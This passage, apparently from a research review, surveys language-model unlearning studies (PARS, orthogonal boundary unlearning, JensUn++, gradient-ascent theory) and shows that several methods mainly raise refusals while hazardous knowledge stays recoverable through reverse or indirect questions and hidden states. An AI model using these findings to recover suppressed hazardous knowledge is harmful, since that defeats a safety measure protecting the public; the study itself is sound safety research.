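Reisizadeh and colleagues designed PARS, a method that also penalises whatever a decoder can reconstruct from the hidden states. On the news articles, PARS removed knowledge more durably than any of the five methods they compared it with. It still scored 40.1 on questions about the forgotten articles, and it scored 41.7 on retained news, close to NPO's score. They tested PARS on the invented authors and the news, not on hazardous knowledge.

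### Refusing more without knowing less

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026), an October preprint, shows suppression that is easy to measure. Its method tries to protect legitimate work that resembles hazardous work. It records a model's internal activity on harmless questions from dual-use fields, finds the directions that account for 95% of that activity, and changes the weights only in the remaining directions. The protected directions made up only about 8% of those available in the edited layers. A gradient-ascent step on 800 passages about hacking then lowers the probability of hazardous text.

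The table gives results for this version of the method on four small open models. The hazardous scores come from all 1,987 WMDP cybersecurity questions, and the middle column is the share of hazardous requests that a model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity score | Hazardous requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 22.5% → 3.9% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
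| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 30.6% → 23.3% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 98.8% → 99.6% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 78.0% → 66.9% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

On Qwen3.5-4B, the score fell from 49.32% to 48.01%, a difference of 26 questions, while the model answered far fewer hazardous requests. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. The results on SmolLM3-3B support this reading. That model almost never refused hazardous requests before or after the edit, because the edit only strengthened refusals that a model already tended to give.

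Granite-4.2-3B is the only model in the table whose hazardous score fell substantially, and its general score fell by twice as much. Ronchetti also found, with other settings and with a second version of the method, that MMLU dropped a lot whenever the hazardous score did. Strong overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge would produce this pattern, as in the earlier example with two weights, but so would a crude edit that damages the whole model.

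The protected directions left about 92% of the space free, so the hazardous knowledge remained for some reason other than a lack of room. Ronchetti also reports that the models still answered nearly all the harmless questions in a set of matched pairs. This test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it could miss a loss of useful expertise.

### How far forgetting spreads beyond the forget set

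In July 2026, Peleg and colleagues tested whether unlearning methods remove a whole topic and nothing else. They used four topics about events and public figures, listed 25 facts for each, and asked about each fact in three ways. For the Challenger space shuttle disaster, a direct question names the disaster and asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was, and an indirect question describes the disaster without naming it. Each question had 15 wordings, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them got the model to reveal it.

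They tested several unlearning methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, first with narrow training data and then with a fuller set. The narrow data contained only direct questions about the disaster, which the model was meant to forget, and questions on related topics, which it was meant to retain. The fuller data added reverse questions to the forget set. To the retained set, it added general knowledge, questions phrased like the forgotten ones, and questions that use the same words for something else. GradDiff, one of the methods, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retained set. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed, trains the model to refuse.

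| Method | Facts still known, narrow data | Facts still known, fuller data | Retained score, narrow data | Retained score, fuller data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

After NPO training on the narrow data, direct questions recovered only 16% of the facts, but reverse questions recovered 92%. NPO had removed the link from the disaster to its details but not the link from the details to the disaster. Training on reverse questions fixed this almost entirely. RMU failed in both conditions. After RMU training on the narrow data, direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts, but every fact could be recovered with at least one question.

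The methods also removed knowledge that the model should have kept. The retained topic closest to the disaster was the shuttle itself, tested with questions unrelated to the disaster. The original model answered 44% of these correctly, and GradDiff and RMU reduced that to zero with narrow data. After narrow training with any method except JensUn++, the model also failed a question about which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice. The word had occurred only in the forget set, so the model learned to avoid it everywhere.

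The fuller data raised GradDiff's retained score from 23.8% to 45.2%, which is evidence that missing information about retained data was part of its problem. But Peleg and colleagues changed the forget data and the retained data together, so the table doesn't separate their effects. NPO's retained score didn't improve. The topics are also much easier to delimit than virology, since someone could list 25 facts about a disaster and check each one.

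### Gradient ascent and dependent data

Forgetting and retaining can also interfere because the two sets of data resemble each other. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main explanation for why gradient ascent performs badly at example deletion. Ascent is meant to lower the model's performance on the forget set alone, but either training on related retained examples pushes it back up, or performance on those examples falls too.

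Their first result concerns a random forget set. A model retrained without these examples has never seen them, so they are equivalent to test data. For a forget set of |U| examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its accuracy on test data by more than a margin t is at most

2e^(−2|U|t²).

If a model retrained without the forget set gets 90% of test examples right, it should get close to 90% of the forget set right too. When the forget set is 1,000 random examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its expected accuracy by more than 5 percentage points is at most 1.3%. A method that lowers accuracy on the forget set to 20% has therefore moved away from the retrained model, and it probably harms test accuracy as well.

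The result doesn't apply directly to hazardous documents, because they aren't a random sample of the whole dataset. But the same reasoning works within a topic. If the developer's forget set is a random sample of the complete concept set, the retrained model will do about as well on the documents in the forget set as on the rest of the concept set.

#### A weight that moves the wrong way

For their second result, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues study logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where each example affects only one weight. They derive exact solutions for the original model, the retrained model and a method that combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retained data. Suppose a developer wants to forget 100 of 1,000 training examples, and that 180 of the 900 retained examples and 10 of the 100 forgotten ones push one weight in the same direction.

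The weight depends on the share of examples that push it up. That share is 190 in 1,000, or 19%, before deletion and 180 in 900, or 20%, after retraining, so the weight should rise slightly. The ascent method subtracts the forget set's share, 10%, from the retained share, which leaves 10%. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the original weight is 0.83, the retrained weight is 0.85 and the ascent method gives 0.57. Every step towards 0.57 moves the weight further from its retrained value, so leaving the model unchanged would be better than stopping the ascent at any point.

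If 30 of the 100 forgotten examples were on this weight, retraining would lower it a little, but the ascent method would push it down without limit, because the forget set's share (30%) would exceed the retained share (20%). This happens because the objective scores the forget set and the retained data as if they were independent. Non-convexity isn't the cause, since the loss is convex in both the original and retrained problems.

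#### Experiments on image classifiers

The experiments used small image classifiers, mainly ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Across many settings, gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retained data, tended either to leave the model close to its starting point or to break it. Some runs succeeded when the forget set had only ten random images, but the developer would have had to know the right learning rate and stopping time in advance. On one forget set, ascent combined with descent came closer to the retrained models without ruining accuracy. It used about a quarter of the compute of full retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

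They did not test language models, and they exclude certified methods from their criticism because those methods don't try to make the model worse on the forget set. Their results measure distance from a retrained model, but a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a topic may accept one that differs from a retrained model. Interference between related examples would still matter, because it is one way useful knowledge gets lost.

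### Matching the failures to their causes

The table sets each failure beside the cause that the deletion theory would suggest and the cause that its critics would suggest.

| Observed failure | Cause suggested by the theory | Cause suggested by the critics | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered models use hazardous facts that a prompt supplies (O'Brien and colleagues) | None, since they never trained on the filtered text | Wrong target | The critics' cause |
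| Refusals rise but hazardous test scores barely change (Ronchetti) | Too many deletions | Suppression instead of removal | Suppression; the number of deletions is untested |
| Hidden states still contain forgotten answers (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | Missing information about retained data | Suppression instead of removal | Suppression; the effect of more retained data is untested |
| Reverse questions bring back forgotten facts (Peleg and colleagues) | Too many deletions | Wrong target, since the forget set covered one kind of question | The critics' cause for NPO; RMU's failure remains unexplained |
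| Nearby facts and unrelated uses of a word disappear (Peleg and colleagues) | Missing information about retained data, or overlap | Wrong target, since nobody had defined what to keep | Both, because the forget and retained data changed together |
| General scores fall along with hazardous ones (Ronchetti) | Overlap | Wrong target, since the facts have legitimate uses | Consistent with overlap, but a crude edit would look the same |
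| Gradient ascent moves away from the retrained model (Mavrothalassitis and colleagues) | Overlap | Wrong target, since ascent seeks a lower score than retraining gives | Both, in small models; untested in language models |

Filtering is the best evidence that overlap does not explain every loss of general ability. In biology, it reduced scores on hazardous-knowledge questions to chance when the answer options were hidden, and general scores hardly changed. However, Granite's losses were in cybersecurity, which neither filtering study covered and where hazardous and legitimate knowledge may be harder to separate.

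None of these experiments tests whether too many deletions cause the failures. A test would need forget sets of increasing size from a single topic, with the same method and the same retained data. Researchers would then compare each unlearned model with one never trained on the deleted documents, to separate the damage caused by the method from the damage caused by the deletion itself. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models and suggest using them to study unlearning methods, so this comparison is possible for biology knowledge in models with 6.9 billion parameters, though only at the few filter strengths they trained.
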